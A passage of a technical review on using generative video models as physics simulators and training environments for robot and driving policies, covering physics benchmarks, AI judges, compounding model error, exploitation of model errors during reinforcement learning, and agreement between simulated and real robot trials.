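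To check their measurements, Gao and colleagues also scored 480 simple animations built to obey the laws. These averaged 97.5 for physics, so wrong formulas are unlikely to explain the low scores, although objects are harder to track in generated videos than in clean animations.

### An earlier benchmark and its scoring

An older benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares generated videos with real ones. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes and interrupts the chain. Each model received the beginning of the video, or a single frame, and generated the next five seconds. The score depended on whether the right amount of movement occurred in the right place at the right time, and on how closely the pixels matched. The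 best model scored 29.5%, where 100% meant matching the real video as well as a second take did.

Some of the missing points were impossible to earn. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports unclear or incorrect prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. In 59 videos, the scoring picked up movement unrelated to the physical effect. Nobody can predict accidental movement, so even a perfect simulator would lose points for missing it. The original formula also gave some experiments more weight than others.

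Rädsch and colleagues corrected all three problems and tested six newer models on both the original benchmark and the corrected one. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This corresponds to about 11 of the 15 possible pairs of models keeping their order. The original benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which of two models simulates physics better.

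### Solving tasks without training for them

Poor results on physics tests haven't settled the question, because video models can also do things that are hard to explain as replaying familiar footage. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, compare them to language models, which learned to translate and write code although their basic training was only to predict text. If predicting text on a large enough scale produces general abilities, predicting video might do the same for vision. Three of the researchers also worked on Physics-IQ, so the work behind the two positions comes partly from the same people.

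The evidence comes from 18,384 videos, mostly generated by Google's Veo 3. The researchers gave the model an image and an instruction but did not train it further. For each of 62 tasks, they generated 12 videos and judged for themselves how many succeeded. These tasks included finding the outlines of objects, simulating buoyancy and air resistance, and rolling a burrito. They measured performance more systematically on seven other tasks.

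Mazes provide the most persuasive evidence that a video model can get the outcome right in an unfamiliar situation, because a new maze has no recorded solution for the model to copy. Veo 3 had to move a red circle along the white paths to a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked the route. It found a valid route through 5×5 mazes within ten attempts in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which came out a few months earlier. This rapid progress is a reason not to assume that the failures of current models are permanent.

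Wiedemer and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. When they asked Veo 3 to complete a random pattern so that it became symmetrical, the first-attempt success rate differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. A benchmark that uses only one prompt per task might therefore underestimate what a model can do. In their view, even a few successes suggest that a model has an ability, while a high success rate shows that it is reliable.

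### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

For a simulator, reliability on a single attempt matters more, because nobody picks the best of ten versions of a frame before the agent receives it. A model with a 14% chance of solving any maze on each attempt would solve about 78% of mazes within ten attempts (1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78). Veo 3's single-attempt rate may well be higher than 14%, but the best-of-ten figure doesn't establish that.

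The maze prompt also states that the video should end with the red circle on the green one, so Veo 3 has to find the path but not the outcome. This makes the task more like the version of *The Flip Test* in which the prompt gives the answer, and the models did much better on that version too. Wiedemer and colleagues left physics out of their systematic tests because other benchmarks already address it, so their evidence on buoyancy and air resistance consists of a few examples.

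Here too, "not trained for" means only that nobody trained the model specifically to outline objects or solve mazes. Its training videos may still have contained something similar. Wiedemer and colleagues noticed that Veo 3 separated objects better against a green background than a white one, and suggest that this comes from the widespread use of green screens. If so, the model still depended on what was common in its data, even for a task it wasn't specifically trained to do.

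So the findings are mostly compatible. A video model may correctly show corks floating and stones sinking, which it can learn from many clips, and still get the outcome wrong when a box sits two centimetres too far over an edge. The findings differ only on progress. Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2 at mazes, while Luo and colleagues found little benefit from newer or larger models. But they didn't test either version of Veo, and nobody has yet run the mazes and the pairs on the same series of models.

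### How reliable are AI judges?

Unlike *BRITE*, several of these tests use AI models to judge the videos, and such judges are weakest on physics, the subject being tested. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which has a judge answer small, linked questions about each video, reports 64.6% accuracy on questions about physics. Gao and colleagues, citing the same work, give 88.4% for questions about objects, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

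How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. In *TAILOR*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters answered the same questions about physical interactions, and Gemini was usually stricter. With the outcome withheld, Gemini's average score for the interaction fell from about 55% with usual tools to 34% with unusual ones and 27% with tools that cannot work. The human average also fell, from 63% to 40% and 34%, so the decline is not an artifact of using Gemini as the judge.

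The judges in *The Flip Test* had an easier job, since they only had to identify what happened, not whether it was physically correct. Even so, Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with a human label on only 79% of 600 videos. If its mistakes were spread evenly, a flawless video model would be scored as solving only about 62% of pairs (0.79 × 0.79). But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the best video model at 86.7% on realistic pairs when the prompt stated the outcome, so judging mistakes are probably rarer when the video is clear. Such mistakes also can't easily explain the control steps, because a strong response to the tipping point would still show if the judge erred equally on both sides of it.

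The two judges gave the same label to 85.8% of the videos. Both are Gemini models and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that the labels are correct. The best video model also comes from Google, which could conceivably have raised its score, but that score was still below chance.

Researchers have tried to narrow the judge's task. *PhyGround* (2026) queries the judge separately on each criterion, asks two or three concrete questions about each physical law, and reports more reliable scores. Gao and colleagues replaced the judge of physics with measurements, but an AI model still checks whether each video is consistent enough to be scored. Only 56.9% of videos of the hardest experiments passed this check, so errors in it could noticeably change the scores.

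When Gao and colleagues compared 917 pairs of videos, their measured physics scores matched a person's ranking more often than an AI judge's scores did, in 51.6% of cases compared with 43.4%. Two people agreed with each other in only 56.6% of cases. A difference of a few points between two video models is therefore weak evidence that one simulates physics better, whether the scores come from measurements, an AI judge or people.

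## What happens when the agent does something the recordings never contained?

In most of the tests so far, a video model received a prompt or a starting image and generated the rest. An agent in a generated environment can also choose an action that does not appear in any of the training recordings. The training data may include similar kitchens, robot arms and cups, but nothing like the jerk of the wrist that the robot tries next.

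### One action per situation

Robot recordings mostly show people or well-trained policies doing a task properly, and driving recordings mostly show careful drivers. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards actions that earned more reward, tries many bad actions at first. Later it concentrates on whatever earns reward in the video model, whether or not it would work in reality. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the generated data then depend on the current policy, and errors compound along the paths it chooses.

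Recordings also tend to contain only one action for each situation. For example, drivers brake at red lights. A model that has learned "cars stop at red lights" therefore predicts these recordings as well as one that has learned "cars stop when the driver brakes". Only a recording of a driver running the light would distinguish the two models. In the earthquake experiment, video models ignored the pendulum's length for much the same reason, since the picture alone was enough to predict the swing. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize the general point that when the data contain only one action per situation, a model can fit every outcome without learning what a different action would have done.

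### Adding noise to a robot's movements

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, measured what this does to a robot policy. They trained a video model on recordings from nine robots and on data from LIBERO, a hand-built simulator of tabletop tasks. The LIBERO data included attempts by OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, so the video model had learned from that policy's usual behaviour. They then ran OpenVLA in both LIBERO and the video model, where GPT-4o watched the generated frames and decided whether the robot had completed its task. (A later version of the work calls the method WorldGym.)

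They added random noise to the policy's actions to take it outside the data. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The first row is the average of their separate results for four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added noise | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

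The smallest amount of noise ruined the policy in LIBERO but made no visible difference in the video model, where the rise from 0.42 to 0.50 is well within the margin of error. The video model's scores were too low for the ordinary policy and too high for the noisy ones, so a developer couldn't correct them by subtracting a constant.

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the video model still ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it did not rank the ordinary policy above the one with a little noise, although the gap between those two was by far the largest in LIBERO. GPT-4o's judging probably didn't cause this error, because it rarely mistook a failure for a success in recorded videos, though generated videos may be harder to judge. The test checks the video model against LIBERO, a hand-built simulator, not against a physical robot.

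### Failed attempts that look successful

Xu and colleagues made more specific changes than random noise, which disturbs a whole attempt. They took successful demonstrations in LIBERO and altered the actions from some point onwards, so that the arm overshot, gripped too weakly or let go too early. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator to see whether it failed. In one group of tasks, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

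Cosmos Policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions and also predicts the coming images and a score for how well the attempt will go. In tests, it gave a score above 0.5 to 79% of the failing sequences and about 70% of the successful ones, so the score did not distinguish failure from success. Yet the same model completed 98% of these tasks when it controlled the robot, which shows that it could do a task well without being able to predict what would happen if the robot did it badly.

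The scores can also be too low. In another group of tasks, Cosmos Policy gave high scores to only 2.5% of the failing sequences, but it also gave low scores to nearly all of the successful ones. In both groups of tasks, the score depended very little on the robot's actions.

The predicted images had a similar problem. On a physical robot arm that had to move a cup, Xu and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, a video model for robots, after fine-tuning it only on successful demonstrations. They compared each predicted ending with recorded images of a success and of a failure. For 27 of 30 failing sequences, the prediction was closer to the success. (Training on deliberately failed attempts as well reduced this to about a third.)

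Stating in the prompt that an action fails doesn't reliably make a video model show the failure. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot video models, the prompt stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model Wan 2.2 showed a clean lift. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that the problem is particularly pronounced in near misses, where a small error in the action makes the attempt fail. That fits the results of *The Flip Test*, in which video models failed to account for which side of a tipping point an object was on.

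### Dangerous steering

Driving models have a similar weakness. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) gave dangerous steering commands to Vista, an earlier video model trained on ordinary driving. In their examples, Vista generated a safe drive instead of following the commands. A policy that practised in such a model could learn that steering towards a barrier is harmless.

They looked for the missing actions in CARLA, where crashes cost nothing. Each dangerous clip came about in two steps:

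1. A competent driving program drove for one second.
2. A second program took over for four seconds and did something reckless. It turned off course, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the car ahead.

CARLA supplied 88,000 clips, about half of them hazardous. The rest of the training data was about 4 million clips of web driving video and 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, a collection of real drives with recorded trajectories. So only about 1% of the clips showed dangerous driving.

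Yang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the generated car's path with the path they had commanded, using 540 real scenes from a data set the model hadn't trained on. The average deviation was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The program that estimates the path has an error of 0.58 even on real video, so the CARLA clips roughly halved the part of the deviation that the video model could have caused.

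However, those commands came from ordinary human driving. Dangerous commands were tested in a preference study, where 15 people each answered 40 questions comparing videos from Vista and two versions of ReSim, one trained with the simulated clips and one without. The full version of ReSim got the most votes for both realism and following the commanded path. This suggests that the car follows dangerous commands, but not that a generated collision unfolds as a real one would.

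Yang and colleagues also used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and a second network scored the videos. Always using the same policy gave a driving score of about 47 out of 100. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 69.7 when the model was trained without the simulated clips and 74.1 when it was trained with them. A perfect choice in every scene would have scored 94.2, so adding the clips closed less than a fifth of the gap between 69.7 and the best possible score.

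The improvement also doesn't show that a video model can extrapolate to dangerous actions by itself. CARLA's code calculates where a car goes after a hard turn or a collision. The video model learned from these results and combined them with realistic streets, so any mistakes in CARLA's physics could carry over too.

Even a familiar action can lead to an outcome missing from the data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave Vista and another driving model, GEM, dashcam footage from just before real crashes. Both often generated a future without a crash. The paper's explanation is that drivers usually resolve a dangerous situation before an accident happens, so the models learned mainly from situations that ended well. A model trained on both accident videos and routine driving predicted collisions more faithfully, with few false alarms.

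Smaller changes of action also cause wrong predictions. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether two driving models could predict what would have happened if the car in a recorded scene had acted differently. They used a controlled simulation in which they knew the correct answer. Both models' predictions were wrong, even though the test covered only a short time in which the other road users would have behaved the same way regardless.

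### How small errors add up

Even a model that follows actions well makes small errors, and a policy encounters many of them in a row. A standard bound in reinforcement learning gives an upper limit on the harm they can do.

The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 1 / (1 − γ) = 100.

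Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε in total variation. This means that no event, such as "the cup falls", gets a probability that is off by more than ε. Then, for any policy,

|true value − value in the model| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

The reasoning has three steps:

1. The best possible future is worth R / (1 − γ) and the worst is worth 0.
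2. An error of ε in the probabilities for a single step can therefore change the value by at most γεR / (1 − γ).
3. The model can make such an error at every step, and adding up the discounted errors multiplies the result by another 1 / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 on a scale of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 on a scale of 10. Looking ten times as far ahead makes the scale 10 times as large but the bound 110 times as large. Even a discount of 0.99 corresponds to only about 100 steps, or about four seconds at Genie 3's 24 frames per second if every frame counts as a step.

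Suppose a car earns 1 point per step until it crashes. In reality, its policy causes a crash with a probability of 1% per step, but the video model never generates one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the policy's true value is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, while its value in the model is 100. An error of one percentage point in the per-step crash probability therefore doubles the policy's estimated value.

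The bound of 99 is twice the actual error of 50 because it counts the same lost future reward more than once. A sharper version, γεR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)), avoids this and gives 50, so the example is the worst case.

### Errors that grow during a rollout

The bound assumes that ε stays the same throughout a rollout. In a video model, ε can grow because the model's own earlier frames look less and less like the recordings it trained on.

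Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured this growth in a video model for robot training. They compared generated rollouts with recordings of the same actions, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The error was 0.047 over 128 frames, 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512, so it roughly doubled when the number of frames quadrupled. The error of another model in the comparison, Cosmos-Predict2, rose from 0.164 to 0.315.

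Some of this growth is avoidable. Jiang and colleagues' model always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene's layout from drifting. In a separate test on one group of tasks, removing the first frame raised the error over 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133.

All of these rollouts used actions from the same kind of policy that produced the training data. An unfamiliar action can immediately introduce a large error, and the model then generates later frames from the faulty one.

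### Why a low average error guarantees little

Developers usually report the average error on recordings held out of training. The bound requires a limit on the error for every action the policy might take, which is a stronger condition. A version that uses average error also holds, but only if the average is taken over the situations and actions that the new policy produces.

Suppose a video model correctly predicts the result of every action except one, such as letting go of a cup in mid-air, which it always gets wrong. If that action occurs once in 10,000 steps of the recordings, the model's average error on them is only 0.0001. If a new policy takes the action once in 10 steps, the average error rises to 0.1, although the model hasn't changed. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound rises from 0.009 to 9 on a scale of 10.

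In principle, a developer could compensate by giving the rare action 1,000 times as much weight in training. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) explains that this helps with actions that are rare in the data but not with actions that are absent. If nobody ever let go of the cup in mid-air, there is no recording to weight. A very large weight is also risky because it makes the model depend heavily on a handful of clips.

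*GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of video models for testing robot policies, argues that accurate replay of recorded actions doesn't show that a model can evaluate a policy. The baseline models in its comparison often produced plausible rollouts but overestimated how often policies succeeded.

### Policies that profit from the errors

So far, the policy has encountered the model's errors by accident. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for actions with high rewards, and some rewards are high only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

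Training can exploit a video model's errors even if they average out to zero. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup in ten ways that each work half the time in reality. The video model overestimates or underestimates each one by 20 percentage points, at random, so some grasps appear to work 70% of the time and others 30%. The chance that the model overestimates at least one of the ten is over 99.9%, and training will favour that one. The policy's success rate then appears to rise from 50% to 70%, but in reality it is still 50%. A policy that can choose among millions of movements has far more opportunities to find such errors.

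In one example, Jiang and colleagues trained a video model on 1,500 attempts in LIBERO by a robot policy that had learned from a single demonstration per task. The policy then practised entirely in the video model, where a small network rewarded it when the generated frames appeared to show a completed task. The policy's success rate in the video model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind.

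Jiang and colleagues then collected 1,000 attempts by the improved policy in LIBERO and trained the video model further on them, after which the two success rates agreed more closely. To check whether this was just because the model had more data, they trained another video model on 2,500 attempts by the original policy. The table shows the resulting policies' average success in LIBERO on two groups of tasks.

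| Data for the video model | Success in LIBERO |
| --- | --- |
| None (policy before practice) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts of the old kind added 1.7 percentage points, while 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7. The more useful data therefore showed what the policy had started doing since the earlier attempts. Similarly, in the experiments with moving balls, filling a gap in the range of speeds helped more than adding clips at familiar speeds.

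The experiment doesn't establish whether the policy was exploiting specific errors or had reached unfamiliar situations where the video model happened to be too optimistic. The network that gave the rewards may also have made mistakes. Whatever the cause, the policy's success in the video model stopped being a good guide to its success in LIBERO, and better coverage of its new behaviour helped. A developer who saw only the rising curve would have had no reason to stop training. One response is to make training more pessimistic, for example by giving unreliable rollouts less weight, as *HaWMPO* (2026) does.

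### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Practice in a video model also produced gains that no bound based on a realistic ε would have guaranteed. In the table, even the policy that practised in the less accurate model improved from 50.0% to 75.8%. On a physical Franka robot arm, Jiang and colleagues' full method raised average success on three tasks from 51% to 80%.

Total variation counts every difference, whether or not it matters. If the clouds in the generated sky never quite match the real ones, ε can be close to 1 and the bound becomes useless, even though clouds make no difference to a robot picking up a banana. To make the bound useful, ε should measure only differences that affect the reward or the policy's decisions, which again requires choosing the right factors.

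The policy can also often recover from a mistake, whereas the worst case assumes that a mistake spoils everything that follows. If the generated arm ends up a centimetre too far to the left, the next frame shows the error and the policy moves the arm back. Short tasks leave less time for errors to build up, so Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts just before the difficult part of a task, often where the policy tended to fail, instead of at the beginning. Without these later starts, average success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

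Finally, a developer who only wants to know which of two policies is better doesn't need accurate values. If the video model overestimates both by the same amount, the comparison is still correct. But this depends on the recordings covering both policies' behavior about equally well. In Quevedo and colleagues' test, the model ranked the noisy policies correctly but failed to rank the ordinary policy above them all.

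Driving is closer to the worst case than picking up a banana, because a robot can usually retry a failed grasp but a driver can't undo a collision.

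## Do results in a generated environment carry over to the real world?

Running the same policy in the generated environment and in reality is the most direct way to find out how much a video model's errors matter. Some robotics researchers test policies in the generated environment and check whether the scores match those from real robots. Others train a policy there and check whether it then does better on a real robot. Good results for one purpose don't guarantee good results for the other. A policy can learn something useful in an environment that scores it too generously, and an environment that scores existing policies correctly may still contain errors that a new policy learns to exploit.

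### Eight robot policies in a Veo simulator

One of the largest comparisons is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). It uses a version of Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, fine-tuned on a large collection of robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and a series of future robot positions, the model generates the video that should follow. It generates four camera views at once because the robot has a camera above it, one at its side and one on each wrist.

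The researchers used the video model to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. Varying the objects, background and wording gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos, and some were in Spanish. Each policy attempted the tasks on a real robot and in the video model, starting from the same camera images. The generated attempts lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether each one succeeded. Including later tests on altered scenes, there were more than 1,600 real trials.

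The generated scores ranked the eight policies accurately and rose roughly in line with the real ones. But they were too low, so a developer who treated them as real-world scores would have underestimated the policies.

Generated and real results could never have agreed perfectly, because the real success rates are themselves estimates. If a policy succeeds about half the time, 80 real attempts give its success rate with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Repeating the real trials could easily reverse the ranking of two policies that differ by less than that.

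### Measuring a wrong ranking

Choromanski and colleagues report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the generated scores rise in an exact straight line with the real ones, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The other measure, *mean maximum rank violation*, shows how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The factor wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator misorders it with. The table shows three imaginary simulators.

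| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Rank violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real success | 80% | 70% | 30% | |
| Simulator A | 50% | 55% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Simulator B | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.27 |
| Simulator C | 8% | 7% | 3% | 0 |

Simulator A swaps the order of policies 1 and 2, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. Policies 1 and 2 each count 0.1 and policy 3 counts 0, for an average of 0.07. Simulator B swaps the order of policies 2 and 3, which is a much worse mistake because their real success rates differ by 40 points. Simulator C gets a perfect score on both measures, although all its success rates are ten times too low.

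### Cloths, soft toys and a pink brush

To find out whether the simulator could predict a policy's performance in unfamiliar scenes, Choromanski and colleagues altered the starting images. An image editor changed the view from above, and a second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views to match. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction
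- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size, as a distraction
- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep, a teacup or a pink brush

They then rebuilt these scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran five of the eight policies in both versions.

For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloths more, and a new object the most. The results of the real trials largely matched this prediction. Across the kinds of change, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06. The simulator's absolute success rates were again too low.

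These figures are based on very few data points. If the calculation covers only the four kinds of change, unrelated, normally distributed numbers would produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. A rank violation above zero also means that the simulator reversed or tied at least one pair of conditions. If it reversed exactly one pair among four conditions, the real success rates of that pair differed by 12 percentage points.

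The generated videos also helped explain the failures. When the instruction was to put the pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana. In many of the failures with new objects, the policy went for something more familiar instead.

### New to the policy, but perhaps not to the video model

Choromanski and colleagues describe these tests as out-of-distribution. This is true for the policies, whose training data did not include the toys or the new objects. But these things may not have been new to the video model. Veo 2 was trained on a broad collection of video before its robot training, and that collection probably included soft toys, teacups and coloured cloths, which are very common objects.

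The edited image also made the video model's task easier, because the toy was already on the table in the first frame. As long as the robot didn't touch it, the video model only had to keep it there. The tests with new objects were more demanding, since the robot had to grasp something unfamiliar. But all five policies did badly at this, which left few successes for the simulator to predict. And when a policy reaches for the banana, the video model is simulating a familiar object. The study therefore provides the least evidence about what would be hardest for a video model to simulate, which is how an unfamiliar object behaves when touched.

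Choromanski and colleagues also report that the simulator simulated contact between the robot and objects poorly, especially when the objects were small. In one example, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. The researchers expect more varied recordings of such interactions to help.

The videos are also limited to eight seconds. That is long enough to put a banana in a bowl but not to clear a table, and it gives errors little time to build up. Choromanski and colleagues name consistent videos of a minute or more as a goal for later work.

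### A correlation of 0.989

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the rollouts to 30 seconds and got an even closer match. They fine-tuned a small version of the video model Wan on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. They then ran eight policies in the model for a total of 4,186 rollouts, each starting from the first camera images of a trial in RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies against each other on real robots with the DROID setup. The policies' scores in the video model correlated at 0.989 with their real RoboArena results.

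Longer rollouts required a change in training, because a model trained on real frames later has to continue from its own imperfect ones. Training it on its own complete rollouts removes this mismatch but makes it follow actions less closely. The generated gripper may have drifted a few centimetres from its recorded position, so the recorded action no longer leads to the recorded result. Jeon and colleagues instead let the model process the earlier frames for a single denoising step, which introduces small errors like those the model makes. Some of the time, they skip this step and use real frames with added noise.

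The 0.989 depends heavily on the scoring. GPT-4o rated each rollout from 0 to 5, and a policy could earn points without completing the task:

| Score | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The policy completed the task |
| 4 | It nearly did, or the video model failed while the robot was handling the object |
| 3 | The video model failed as the robot touched the object |
| 2 | The robot moved near the object |
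| 1 | The video model failed before the robot reached the object |
| 0 | Anything else |

With plain success rates, the correlation was 0.901. The graded scores are a sensible way to rank policies, because a policy isn't penalized when an object falls apart in the generated video. Jeon and colleagues found that such failures mostly happened after contact, when objects disintegrated or changed shape. But with graded scores, a policy also gets credit for reaching the right object even if the video model gets the rest wrong, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence that the model predicts outcomes correctly.

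GPT-4o was also lenient. In a check of about 100 rollouts, its scores were about one point higher than human judges' scores, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944.

Correlations also depend on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator's scores equal the real success rates plus random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real rates have a standard deviation of s points, the expected correlation is roughly

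r = s / √(s² + 5²)

This gives a correlation of 0.97 for a mixed group of policies with s = 20, but only 0.51 for several versions of one policy with s = 3, even though the simulator is the same. Developers often need to choose between similar versions, so a high correlation over a mixed group may overstate how much the simulator will help them.

Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to move the scenes to eight extreme places, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena results, so the policies kept much the same order. But the RoboArena results come from ordinary places, and nobody ran the robots in a real mine. If a different policy worked best in real mines, the high correlation would mean that the simulator's results were wrong.

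### A simulator that scores slightly too high

In a third comparison, the simulated tasks were much closer to the training data. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained small video models on individual tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block or placing a mug on a plate. For each real-world task, one person spent about six hours recording some 600 episodes of free play with the robot. The models run at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card and remain stable for more than ten minutes.

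Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of their training, on four tasks. Scores in the simulator again correlated strongly with scores in the real world. On every task except pushing the T-shaped block, the policies tended to do slightly better in the simulator than in reality.

All the starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution. The result shows that a modest set of recordings can produce a useful simulator of one task on one table, but it provides no evidence about unfamiliar situations.

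The direction of the error also varies between simulators. The Veo simulator scored policies too low, and this one scored them slightly too high. In Quevedo and colleagues' noise test, one video model erred in both directions. Developers therefore have to measure each simulator's bias with real trials.

### From a ranking to a failure rate

A ranking is enough to choose between two policies. To decide whether either policy is safe enough, a company needs to know how often it fails, and even a perfect ranking doesn't provide this, as simulator C in the example shows. For common failures, a developer can use real trials to convert simulator scores into estimates of real success rates. If policies that score 40% and 50% in the simulator succeed in 60% and 75% of real trials, the developer can draw a line through these points and estimate the real success rate of a policy that scores 45%.

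This doesn't work for rare failures, because the real trials hardly contain any. If a policy succeeds in all of n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 80 perfect trials, that limit is close to 4%. To show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A generated environment can easily supply that many. Jeon and colleagues needed 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor for their comparison of eight policies, so 30,000 rollouts would take some 700 hours. The trouble is that the environment makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a policy really fails with probability p. The simulator turns a fraction m of these failures into successes, and a fraction f of the real successes into failures. The failure rate it reports is then

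p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A policy might fail once in 10,000 attempts (p = 0.0001) and be tested in a simulator that misses half of all failures and shows one in every 1,000 successes as a failure. Its simulated failure rate would be 0.00105, about ten times too high, and about 95% of the simulated failures would not happen in reality. A policy that never fails would have a simulated failure rate of 0.00100. More rollouts would make both estimates more precise, but they wouldn't remove the simulator's own errors. A false failure rate of one in 1,000 would be very good by current standards, since even the best-matched simulators had visible trouble with contact.

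The opposite error is more dangerous. If the video model never generates a crash, m is 1 and the reported rate stays the same no matter how often the policy would really crash. Driving models trained mostly on situations that ended well come close to this.

Rankings can be misleading about rare events too, because they depend mostly on common failures. Suppose one policy drops a cup in 10% of attempts and another in 20%. The first will rank higher even if it crushes somebody's finger once in 1,000 attempts and the second never does.

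### Searching for dangerous behaviour

A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to find dangerous failures than when it is used to measure how often they occur, because a developer can check each suspected failure in reality. Choromanski and colleagues tried this with edited scenes that contained a hazard. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and where the instruction left room for a mistake.

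In one generated scene, a person's hand is near a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot reaches for the block and touches the hand. In another, a pair of scissors is lying on a laptop, and the robot, told to close the laptop, closes it on the scissors. When Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

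This is a promising use of a generated environment, partly because the robot's movement towards the hand already counts as a failure, so the video model doesn't have to predict an injury or a broken screen. The method is less suited to dangers that only appear in the outcome, such as a glass that tips over when the gripper brushes it. The confirmed cases also don't show how many dangerous behaviours the search missed.

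### Practice in a video model

For training, the question is whether practice in a video model improves a real robot more than the alternatives do. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared it with two of them, imitation of recorded demonstrations and practice in a hand-built simulator. They started with a version of the robot policy OpenVLA that had learned from demonstrations, and improved it in WorldGym, the video model from Quevedo and colleagues' work. Each round of practice had three steps:

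1. The policy made eight attempts at a task in the video model, all from the same starting image.
2. GPT-4o looked at the generated frames and gave each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. It then made the actions in attempts with positive results more likely and those in the others less likely.

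If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each success then counts +1.62 and each failure −0.54. If all eight fail, each failure counts 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

The hand-built simulator, SIMPLER, includes digital copies of the real test scenes. An automated test station then measured how often the policies succeeded on a real robot arm. In the table, "more imitation" refers to a policy that learned to copy successful attempts from the video model.

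| Real task | Demonstrations only | More imitation | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the video model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

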